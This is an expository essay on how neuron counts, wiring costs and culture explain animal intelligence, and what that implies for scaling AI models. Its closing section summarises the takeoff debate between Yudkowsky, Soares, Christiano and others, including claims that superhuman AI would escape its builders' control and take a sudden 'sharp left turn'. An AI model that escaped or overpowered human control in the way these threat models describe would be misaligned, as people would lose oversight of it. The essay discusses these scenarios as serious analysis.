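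If researchers report only whether each species passed a test, a steady rise in ability can also look like the sudden arrival of a new one, as it can in language models. Suppose an animal has ten trials with two options each and must get at least nine right to pass, because an animal that guesses will get eight or more right about 5 percent of the time. Animals that choose correctly 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time on average will pass 15, 38 and 74 percent of the time, respectively. Species averages over many trials are much more informative, but they still hide differences between species that all succeed and between species that all guess.

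### A gradual trend or a threshold

None of the four main studies shows a threshold in neuron count. They weren't designed to find one, because their models mostly assume that ability changes smoothly with brain size or neuron count. Suppose that every species with fewer than 3 billion cortical neurons scored 40 percent on some test and every species with more scored 80 percent. A straight line fitted to these scores would still slope upwards, and a researcher who fitted nothing else would report a gradual trend.

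Duane Rumbaugh found that better initial learning hindered lemurs but helped great apes when he swapped the rewards. This is the closest thing to evidence for a sharp change, but the effect of earlier learning could also shift gradually from harmful to helpful across species, without a sudden change in the brain.

The neuron counts of living primates are also too widely spaced to settle this. Large monkeys such as baboons have around 3 billion cortical neurons, chimpanzees and bonobos have 7 billion or more by the formula in Bryer's study, and humans have 16 billion. If apes can do something that monkeys can't, the difference may have arisen suddenly at 5 billion or built up gradually from 3 to 7 billion, and there is no living primate in that gap to test. Elephants are in the gap, with 5.6 billion cortical neurons, but their brains follow different scaling rules and their bodies require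 different tests.

Birds would make a better test. Researchers have counted the neurons of more than 100 species, and the counts include many intermediate values, although they stop at around 2 billion in the pallium. Researchers could train a few dozen species on a task with graded difficulty, such as patterns of two, three, four and five items, until each animal stopped improving. Recording every trial would let them test whether performance rises smoothly with the number of neurons or jumps at some point. If there is a real threshold, members of a species near it might split into clear successes and clear failures, much as small transformers did when they differed only in their random seeds. If ability grows gradually, most individuals should perform somewhere between those extremes.

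Parrots and crows both evolved large numbers of pallial neurons from ancestors with fewer. A jump in ability at the same neuron count in both groups would be strong evidence that number matters by itself. If the jump came at very different counts, or in only one group, wiring or upbringing would be a better explanation.

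## What wiring costs do to large brains and large models

Neuron counts don't include the connections between neurons, which get harder to provide as a brain grows. If a large brain can't connect its neurons as fully as a small one does, growth may change its layout without a separate evolutionary innovation. The capacity view and the architecture view would then both be partly right.

### The arithmetic of connecting neurons

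If each of *N* neurons connects directly to every other, the network has *N*(*N* − 1) links, or roughly *N*². Ten times the neurons therefore need a hundred times the links. For the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, the total comes to about 2.6 × 10^20. If each link were a separate fibre one centimetre long and 0.3 micrometres thick, the fibres would fill 180,000 cubic metres, or about 70 Olympic swimming pools. (They would also have to be much longer than a centimetre to cross such a mass.)

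If every neuron instead keeps the same number of links whatever the size of the brain, the total number of links grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but a neuron in a brain with ten times as many neurons reaches a tenth of the share. With 10,000 links, a neuron can contact one in every 1,400 neurons in a mouse's cortex, but only one in every 1.6 million in a human's. Signals also need more steps to reach every neuron in a larger cortex. Two steps can reach at most 100 million neurons, which is enough for the mouse's cortex, but the human cortex needs at least three.

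A compromise is to let each neuron's links grow with the square root of *N*. Any neuron can then in principle reach any other in two steps, because √*N* × √*N* = *N*. Ten times the neurons need about 32 times the total links. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, argued that the cortex does something like this. With ten times the grey matter, the share of neurons that each neuron reaches falls by a little over half, but any two neurons stay about two links apart. His argument assumes that neurons spread out in much the same way in all large brains, but later cell counts showed that they barely spread out in primates.

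### White matter grows faster than grey matter

Grey matter contains the bodies of the neurons and most of their synapses. White matter consists largely of the long axons that connect distant areas, and gets its colour from myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up signals. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared the two in 59 species of mammals. They found that the volume of white matter rises as the volume of grey matter *G* to the power of 1.23, so ten times the grey matter comes with 17 times the white matter. They explained the exponent like this:

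1. Each square millimetre of cortex sends out roughly the same total cross-section of long fibres in every species. The volume of white matter is therefore proportional to the cortex's surface area times the average length of a fibre.
2. Fibre length grows with the width of the brain, or about *G*^0.33.
3. Surface area equals volume divided by thickness. The cortex thickens as about *G*^0.10, so its area grows as *G*^0.90.
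4. Multiplying area by length gives *G*^1.23.

Other researchers have found different exponents. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, found 1.28 for the neocortex of 45 mammals and 1.13 for the cerebellum. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, found 1.16. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate*, found 1.10 for 14 primates, with a margin of error that just includes 1, which would mean simple proportion. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* concludes that no single rule covers all mammals.

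The differences between groups are much larger when researchers compare white matter with the number of neurons. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that ten times the cortical neurons come with about 100 times the white matter in rodents, but only 12 times in primates. They estimated how each component changes with the number of neurons, and the exponents add up to the one for white matter:

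| What changes as the cortex gains neurons | Exponent in rodents | Exponent in primates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Share of neurons connected through the white matter | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Average length of a fibre | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Average cross-section of a fibre | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Volume of white matter (the sum) | 2.01 | 1.08 |

The rodent exponent of 2 is the same as if every neuron connected to every other, but it arises because each long fibre gets longer and thicker while the number of these fibres grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Primates save space by sending a smaller share of their neurons' axons through the white matter and by folding the cortex more, which shortens the routes between areas. These estimates come from only five rodents, ten primates and a tree shrew. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues inferred total fibre length from the number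 of non-neuronal cells in the white matter, many of which make myelin, rather than measuring the fibres directly.

### Fewer direct connections and longer delays

Ardesch and colleagues used diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of fibres by the direction water moves along them, to study how brain size affects the layout of these connections. They divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and checked which pairs were directly connected. In the galago, a small primate with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres, 52 percent of pairs were connected, compared with 31 to 37 percent in great apes, including humans.

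The remaining connections were also more local. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36 percent of the total in the galago, 41 percent in chimpanzees and 60 percent in humans. In larger brains, getting from one region to another took more steps, and a region's neighbours were more likely to connect to each other. Half of the species were represented by only one brain, and diffusion scans both miss real fibres and report false ones, so the general trend is more reliable than the value for any one species.

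Puxeddu and colleagues found a similar trend across mammals in the brain's modules, which are groups of regions with more connections to each other than to the rest of the brain. In larger brains, the modules were denser and more compact, and the longest connections were more likely to run between modules than within them. The correlations with brain volume were moderate, at 0.47 for density and 0.35 for the long connections.

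Long connections also slow a large brain down. Signal speed rises roughly in proportion to an axon's diameter, so the exponent for delay is the exponent for fibre length minus half the exponent for cross-sectional area. With ten times the cortical neurons, an average signal through the white matter takes about 3.5 times as long in rodents, but only about 1.6 times as long in primates. Connections also use a lot of energy. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, communication accounts for four-fifths of the energy that the human cortex uses.

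However, Kaiser (2023), in *Connectomes*, describes modular wiring in animals as small as the nematode and the fruit fly. Larger brain size may strengthen a modular layout, but it can't be the only reason brains have one. Kaiser also notes that the neurons of the nematode and the cortical areas of the macaque are arranged in ways that use more wiring than necessary. Brains evidently have some long connections because they are useful.

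### Division between the hemispheres

In the 1990s James Ringo and colleagues suggested that the two hemispheres do different jobs because signals take time to travel between them. They estimated that an average-sized fibre with myelin takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal between the temporal lobes on either side of the human brain. A round trip would take twice as long. A task that needs many rapid exchanges is therefore quicker to do within one hemisphere, and this advantage should be greater in larger brains.

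The anatomy mostly fits this idea. The hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of fibres. Ardesch and colleagues found one square centimetre of it for every 90 square centimetres of cortical surface in the galago, every 132 in chimpanzees and every 211 in humans. Larger primate brains also had more differences in wiring between left and right. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found that larger human brains favour connections within a hemisphere over connections between the two (*The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*). But Puxeddu and colleagues found no relationship between brain volume and how often modules span both hemispheres.

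Behavioural data support the idea less. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested preregistered predictions using data on which hand or paw 28 species prefer to use. They expected species with larger brains to have fewer animals with no preference, but brain mass didn't predict this. Species with larger brains did have more animals that preferred the right, as expected, but they had fewer that preferred the left, where the prediction was more.

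Two of the six predictions held. But three of the six repeated the other three with neuron count in place of brain mass, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.99, so this amounts to one success in three. Paw preference is only one form of asymmetry, and Ringo's argument applies best to tasks where a few hundredths of a second matter, such as telling speech sounds apart.

### How birds keep connections short

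Crows and parrots keep signal distances short by packing small neurons close together. A raven's brain has about a twenty-fifth of the volume of a chimpanzee's, so a signal crossing it travels only about a third as far. Neurons in parrots and songbirds are packed so densely that they leave little room for long fibres, which suggests that most of them are small and connect locally, while a minority carry signals over longer distances. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) add in *Why birds are smart* that pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian ones, which helps birds sustain large numbers of them.

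Birds have a modular forebrain. In *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013) mapped the pigeon forebrain by combining four decades of experiments with tracers, substances that travel along axons and show where they lead. The map has 52 regions and 344 connections, about 13 percent of the number possible. The regions form clusters linked by a core of well-connected hubs, as in cats and macaques. Pigeons don't match crows on difficult tasks, so this layout alone doesn't give an animal crow-like abilities.

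### From reorganisation to new functions

Some biologists argue that growth forces a brain to reorganise, and that this can give it new functions. As distant areas lose their direct connections, each area has to do more of its work locally. It can then specialise, and may come to do something that no part of the smaller brain did. The usual example is language, which depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people. Ardesch and colleagues cite proposals that division between the hemispheres helped language to evolve, and they see the human brain's specialisation as a predictable result of scaling up a primate brain.

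Scans support the first part of this argument, but there is much less evidence that specialisation leads to new functions. Children who lose the left hemisphere early in life can often learn to speak with the right, so language doesn't need two hemispheres with different jobs. Elephants and many whales have larger brains than humans and should have faced more pressure to reorganise, yet nobody has shown that they have a comparable set of new abilities. Specialisation, among many other things, might still have helped language evolve.

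Reorganisation may also only limit the damage from longer distances. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues made a rough estimate of the white matter's computing capacity by dividing the number of neurons it connects by the average delay. With ten times the cortical neurons, capacity rises only 2.8-fold in rodents and 4.5-fold in primates. By this estimate, the primate layout scales better than the rodent one, but both have diminishing returns. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that a law of diminishing returns "is very likely" when a brain adds cells.

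### Distance and signal speed as limits on intelligence

Dicke and Roth (2015) use these limits to explain why ranking animals by brain size or neuron count does not give the order they would expect. They think the best guide to a mammal's intelligence combines the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them and the speed of signals along axons. On this view, an extra neuron adds less if it is far from the others or its signals are slow.

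Their best case is the African elephant, whose cortex has twice the mass of a human's but a third as many neurons, so its neurons are on average about 1.8 times as far apart. *Evolution of Cognitive Brains* (Roth and Dicke, 2017) reports that elephants learned by trial and error to pull in food with a string, but that most seemed unable to apply the skill to similar tasks. Captive elephants also failed to learn to retrieve food with a stick. These comparisons with primates may not be fair, though, because trunks and hands are very different.

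This explanation is now less necessary for whales. Roth and Dicke credited whales with at least as many cortical neurons as great apes and asked why whales weren't more intelligent. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found that the minke whale has only about a third as many as a gorilla, so neuron count alone would predict intelligence between that of monkeys and great apes. Dolphins pose the opposite problem, because they may be more capable than the explanation predicts. Roth and Dicke say dolphins seem better at imitation than any other non-human mammal.

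They also ask why some monkeys with about a billion cortical neurons seem as intelligent as great apes with five to eight times as many. In one experiment, capuchins, bonobos and chimpanzees all learned to choose an intact string over a broken one to get a reward, and the monkeys did as well as the apes. Distance and speed can explain only part of this. With the primate exponents above, having seven times as many neurons increases the average delay by about 45 percent but still gives about 3.5 times the capacity. So apes should still do much better, unless the test was too easy or too hard to reveal the difference.

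Density matters less than number in some comparisons. *Of mice and men* reports 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in the mouse's temporal cortex and 25,700 in the human's. Mouse neurons are closer together and connect over shorter distances, but humans have about a thousand times as many cortical neurons. The account therefore needs a rule for weighing number against density, distance and speed. If researchers choose the weights after seeing how intelligent each species is, they can make the account fit a small number of species almost regardless of whether it is true.

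Birds fit Dicke and Roth's account fairly well, since the short distances between their neurons help explain how a raven competes with an ape that has several times as many neurons. However, small neurons also have thin, slow axons, which takes away some of the advantage. Güntürkün and colleagues instead emphasise neurons in associative areas, which lie between the senses and the muscles. They say that crows have roughly as many of these neurons as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex, but admit that this comparison favours the crows, because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too.

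### Which wiring costs AI models share

A language model's connections also grow with the square of its width. In each layer of GPT-3, each of 12,288 numbers connects to each of 49,152 units, which takes 604 million parameters. Doubling both widths would quadruple that number.

A model's connections are numbers in a computer's memory, so they have no length. An engineer can swap any two units in a layer, along with their parameters, and the model will give the same output. Swapping two neurons on opposite sides of a brain would require longer fibres for both. Nothing built into a standard model therefore favours local connections or placing related units close together, even when the model is bigger.

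The speed of a large model depends mainly on how fast the hardware can move numbers to the circuits that use them. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 occupies 350 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read all of it to generate a token. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, reads about 8 terabytes per second. Two of them could hold the model, but they couldn't give one user more than about 46 tokens per second, however fast they did the arithmetic. Serving many users with each reading shares that work among them but doesn't raise the limit for any one user. Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that memory and the links between chips, more than arithmetic, now limit how well hardware runs language models.

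Larger models need many chips, so location matters to some extent. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chips exchanged about 160 gigabytes per second within a server, but only about 40 between servers. This resembles the brain's bias towards local connections, but the chips are limited much more by how much data a link can carry than by distance. Light in an optical fibre travels about 5,000 kilometres in the 25 milliseconds that a signal takes to cross between a person's temporal lobes.

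Moving data could eventually limit how large AI models grow. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) that three-month training runs would start to use chips much less efficiently above about 10^28 operations, around 100 times the largest run at the time. Developers can redesign a model more freely than a species can redesign its brain, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph added that developers might push this limit much higher by processing more text at once or by building models with fewer, wider layers.

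The *N*² problem also appears in attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens to process each token. If the model compares each token with every earlier one, an input ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. A million tokens need 500 billion comparisons for each attention head. The model must also keep a record of every token in memory. DeepSeek puts this at 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for its own V3 model, or 516 and 70 gigabytes for a million tokens.

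Some developers have limited long-range connections, much as evolution did in large brains. In five of every six layers of Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, each token can attend only to the nearest 1,024 tokens before it, while in the sixth it can attend to the whole input. Most connections are therefore short, though "short" refers to distance in the text, not in the hardware. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released later that year, instead uses a quick scoring step to choose up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each token to attend to, wherever they are in the text. A brain would need a lot of extra wiring to make such temporary connections between any two distant points.

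### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each token. Within a layer, it replaces one large block of units with many smaller blocks called experts. A small component called a router gives each expert a score for the current token *x*, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer's output is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₖ*E*ₖ(*x*)

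where

- *k* is the number of experts chosen;
- *E*₁(*x*) to *E*ₖ(*x*) are the outputs of those experts;
- *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are weights based on the router's scores.

In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and one further expert processes every token. DeepSeek estimates that training the model takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token. To limit traffic between servers, DeepSeek also restricts each token to experts on at most four servers.

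Experts in a mixture-of-experts model only partly resemble cortical modules. A visual area of the cortex gets most of its input from particular other areas and does related work over long periods. In a mixture-of-experts model, the outputs of the chosen experts go back into a shared list of numbers after every layer, and the next layer's router can send the token to any expert, within limits such as DeepSeek's. Developers also train routers to spread the work fairly evenly, because an idle expert wastes hardware. This can hinder specialisation when some kinds of text are much more common than others.

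Experts do specialise, but often not by subject. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Albert Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which experts handled topics such as biology or philosophy. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, and often sent the same word in code to the same expert. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found stronger specialisation in *OLMoE* (2024), where some experts were much more active on code or scientific papers.

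Deliberate training can produce a more brain-like division of labour, which the need to save computation had not produced by itself. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each layer four experts, based on brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained each expert on a small set of suitable examples, and much of the division survived later training on ordinary data. For instance, removing the logic experts hurt performance on mathematics.

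### Networks trained with a wiring penalty

Researchers can also add a penalty for wiring to artificial networks, which normally have none. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks by random mutation and selection. The networks' task was to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained certain patterns. Networks selected only for correct answers became tangled, while those also selected for fewer or shorter connections became much more modular, and many used separate modules for the two halves. The more modular networks also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task.

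This is some of the best evidence that saving on wiring can make new functions easier to acquire. It also fits Barron and colleagues' theory, in which a new layout spreads because it is efficient and only later makes new abilities possible. But the task had two separable halves, which suits a modular network, and the researchers added the wiring cost without making the networks larger.

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues used ordinary training in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks* (2023). They gave each of 100 units a fixed position in a three-dimensional box and trained the network to remember a goal and then choose a step towards it. Training minimised

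task error + *γ* × the sum of |*w*| × *d* × *c* over all connections

where

- *w* is the strength of a connection;
- *d* is the distance between the two units it joins;
- *c* measures how easily signals pass between those units through the network as a whole;
- *γ* sets how much wiring costs relative to mistakes.

The researchers trained 1,000 networks with a penalty on the length of connections and another 1,000 with a penalty only on their strength. The networks penalised for length became more modular, and units with related roles ended up near each other. Both groups had the same number of units, so size can't explain the difference. But both groups also did the same task, so the experiment shows that wiring costs can change a network's layout, not that the new layout brings new abilities.

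A modular layout doesn't guarantee that the modules do different jobs. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), using networks with two modules that each received a different image of a handwritten character. The modules specialised reliably only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. They were more likely to specialise when the task had clearly separable parts and when the network had few resources to spare. Adding parameters gives a model more resources, so if this result holds in large models, growth alone could make specialisation less likely. In a brain, by contrast, each added neuron makes long connections scarcer for the rest.

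## What explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and humans last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and their brains still have much the same design. Humans have built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon, while the most advanced chimpanzee technology is sticks and stones used to get at food. People who expect sudden progress in AI often cite this comparison, and some writers on AI conclude from it that a small change to a learning system can make it vastly more powerful.

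### The argument from a modest change in the brain

In its usual form, the argument has five steps:

1. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and follows a similar design.
2. Six million years is too short for evolution to have added many complicated new parts, so the two brains differ by relatively few changes.
3. Humans developed science and advanced technology, and no other species has come close.
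4. A modest increase in scale, perhaps with a few improvements in design, can therefore produce an enormous increase in power.
5. AI developers make changes of that size all the time, so one of them could turn a fairly harmless model into a very powerful one with little warning.

The first step is roughly right for whole brains, but in the cortex the estimated ratio is closer to two. The third step is true of humans as a species but not as individuals, since nobody could build a power station alone. Much of our technology also came long after the larger brain. People with brains about as big as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and modern science about 400.

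The argument's best-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks most of the difference is probably in the brain's algorithms rather than its size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts the human brain at four times the size of a chimpanzee's but thinks this reveals very little. He argues that humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. His version therefore gives no size at which to expect a jump, and he writes that "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed" because better algorithms keep changing what hardware can do.

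He does draw one conclusion from brain size. If evolution found a way of wiring brains that needed fewer neurons for the same thinking, animals that already thought well enough for their needs would evolve smaller brains, because neurons use a lot of energy. Our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used. The reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't identify what made thinking more valuable. Either a better brain design or a growing stock of things to learn from other people could have done so.

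Yudkowsky also allows that more of the same could be enough. In a nuclear pile, each neutron leads to *k* new neutrons on average. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and sustains itself if *k* is above 1, and adding identical uranium bricks raises *k*. In 1942 Enrico Fermi calculated in advance that his pile would pass this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. An AI that can improve itself might pass a similar threshold when its developers add computing power, but Yudkowsky sees very little way to estimate the probability, because nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

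Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to human intelligence in the first chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about humanity's "special power" (supplemented online by *Resources for Chapter 1*). They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The comparison with chimpanzees supports part of that case because it shows how much power one species can gain over another, but it is weaker evidence about how suddenly AI would gain such an advantage.

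### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will have almost as much effect on the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they resemble slightly worse humans but have almost none of humans' power.

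Christiano argues that the gap arose because evolution didn't select for technological ability. Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, and a slight gift for engineering would have done little to help a chimpanzee do that. The ability could therefore stay near zero for millions of years and then rise sharply as a side effect of other changes. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If an easy change made a chimpanzee-like system much better at science, they would want it immediately. An AI with the brainpower of a chimpanzee would then be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and later improvement would be more gradual.

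According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, Richard Ngo named this reply in 2020. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he splits it into two claims, that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that simple changes that improve culture must exist, because evolution found some. The reply depends on whether developers would miss the equivalent changes in AI. They can be slow to find them, since they took years after GPT-3 to train models to reason at length in writing.

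Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution hadn't selected for building power stations, but thought this made the outcome more telling, because selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals had produced a brain that could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be small changes that improve a mind at a huge range of tasks, and that AI developers could come across one.

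He also denied that having most of a technology gives you most of its effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower versions of the Flyer, and chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Even if the first general AI is weak, its developers can give it 100 times the hardware, which evolution could not do with a human brain.

Yudkowsky conceded that AI training lets models learn shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees, so they might develop more smoothly than apes did. He also found it plausible that AI would become general while still less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain.

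His answer shows that such a change is possible, but not that developers will find it late, when they already have enough hardware to make the result dangerous. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect smoother progress from developers than from evolution, but no way to tell how much smoother.

### Knowledge that accumulates over generations

Much of the gap may come from what people learn from one another. In Harvard Magazine, Henrich points to European explorers who were stranded in the Arctic or Australia and often couldn't find food or make clothes. Local people, with the same kind of brain, had lived there for thousands of years. Henrich thinks larger and better-connected populations accumulate know-how faster. In Polynesia and Oceania, islands with more people had more sophisticated fishing tools, and innovation in Britain rose after the government introduced a cheap national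 postal service in 1840.

Henrich also argues that the human brain tripled in size over the past two million years because people had more and more cultural knowledge to acquire and store, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect. This growth in knowledge would explain why the benefits of extra thinking kept outweighing its drawbacks, without any breakthrough in the brain's design.

The explorers are good evidence that a clever person can't simply work out how to survive in a strange place. But everyone in these examples is human, so the examples can't explain why humans have kayaks and chimpanzees don't. As Yudkowsky argues, chimpanzees probably wouldn't understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. Some change in the individual must have come before culture or developed alongside it.

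That change may have been quite small. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, find no uniquely human trait that explains human thinking by itself. They describe humans as all-rounders whose abilities reinforce one another. Until they are eight or nine, children are no better than tool-using animals at making a tool unaided, such as a hook from a piece of wire, which a crow has managed. But two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching others. Humans also copy steps that do nothing, such as tapping a box before raking out a reward, while chimpanzees leave them out. Copying every step makes sense when a learner can't see why a technique works.

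Other animals have culture too. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that this is largely settled for apes, and that researchers now argue about which kinds of social learning each species uses. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), two groups of chimpanzees failed for three months to work a puzzle box. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned the skill. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result in insects with about a million neurons, so this kind of learning doesn't need a large brain.

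Japanese macaques have modified a tradition. They began by washing sweet potatoes in fresh water, and within a decade they were also dipping them in the sea between bites. But no species except humans is known to have made a series of improvements as long as the one that led to the kayak. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes a common view that humans differ from other apes mainly in how faithfully they copy and in how often and quickly they invent things and spread them.

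A small difference in copying accuracy could have a very large effect. Suppose a technique has 20 steps, a learner copies each one correctly with probability *p*, and every expert has five learners. Each expert then produces an average of 5 × *p*^20 new experts. At a *p* of 0.90 this is 0.6, so the technique dies out. At 0.95 it is 1.8, so the technique spreads and someone can improve it. This average works like *k* in the nuclear pile. On these assumptions, slightly better copying could determine whether a species keeps and improves its techniques, even though nobody testing individuals would notice a jump.

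### The same tests for apes and toddlers

If humans are mainly better at learning from others, the advantage should show up in children before they start school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did the 16 tasks that Pika's team later adapted for ravens. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes by about the same amount on physical and social tasks. If the cultural explanation is right, they should have done better only on the social tasks.

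| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

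The results fit the cultural explanation very well, but the averages depend heavily on a few trials. The test of learning from a demonstration had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. In one physical task, each participant had a single try at using a stick to reach a reward, and 74 percent of chimpanzees did so, compared with 23 percent of children. Without that task, the children would lead by 80 to 63 percent on understanding causes and by about five points on the physical tasks overall. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

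Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this experiment among nine that they think fail to separate the effects of species from those of upbringing. The children had grown up among people who pointed things out to them, and had a parent beside them during the tests. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, and did the tests through mesh or a plastic window. In an earlier experiment on pointing, children did better than apes on average, but the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children.

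A barrier or a strange room should also have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees matched the children. Inexperience with human gestures is harder to dismiss, because it would mostly affect the social tasks. Herrmann's team note, though, that their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and that the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects. Two human-raised apes are also too few to settle much. But early experience clearly matters. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees that had been deprived during their first two years. Even after six years in the same facility, they did worse than mother-raised chimpanzees at adjusting when the rewarded choice changed.

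The monkeys' scores in Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer's *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) suggest that the tests also separate species poorly. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, even the parrots that were often just guessing matched chimpanzees on the social tasks. Equal scores on the physical tasks are therefore weak evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees are equally capable.

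These results are even weaker evidence against the capacity theory, which credits humans with more memory and faster learning of every kind. A two-year-old's brain is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children had reached the same level in a quarter of the time, which is consistent with faster learning. The experiment does show quite convincingly that these toddlers learned from human demonstrations much better than these apes did.

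### What each explanation predicts for AI

If scale alone explains the gap, then making a model about three times larger should sometimes transform it. Developers have tried this many times. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, most of them two or three times larger than the one before. Some test scores jumped, but no step between neighbouring sizes produced a change like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A threefold increase might still have that effect at some larger size, but it evidently doesn't in general.

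If better algorithms explain the gap, the jump should follow a change in design or training, and nobody could predict it from model size. The closest example so far is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024 and which greatly improved models without changing their architecture. AI Frontiers wrote in September 2025 that AI systems had gone from fumbling at basic reasoning to drafting legal briefs and diagnosing illnesses at expert level in two years. But the improvement came through a series of models that people were already using, which is closer to what Christiano expected than to a single leap. Yudkowsky could reply that the decisive change hasn't happened yet, and this record doesn't rule that out.

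If culture explains the gap, AI may have no equivalent jump ahead of it. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference between humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". A species can gain language and cumulative culture only once. On this view, language models have already taken the cultural step, because they acquire the results of both by training on an enormous amount of human writing.

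In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how animals and models learn. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in AI abilities.) Evolution slowly adjusts how animals learn, but each animal starts its own learning from scratch and loses the results when it dies. Once people could pass on what they had learned, they no longer lost most of it when they died, and progress sped up enormously. AI developers adjust the same parameters throughout training and keep the result, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate.

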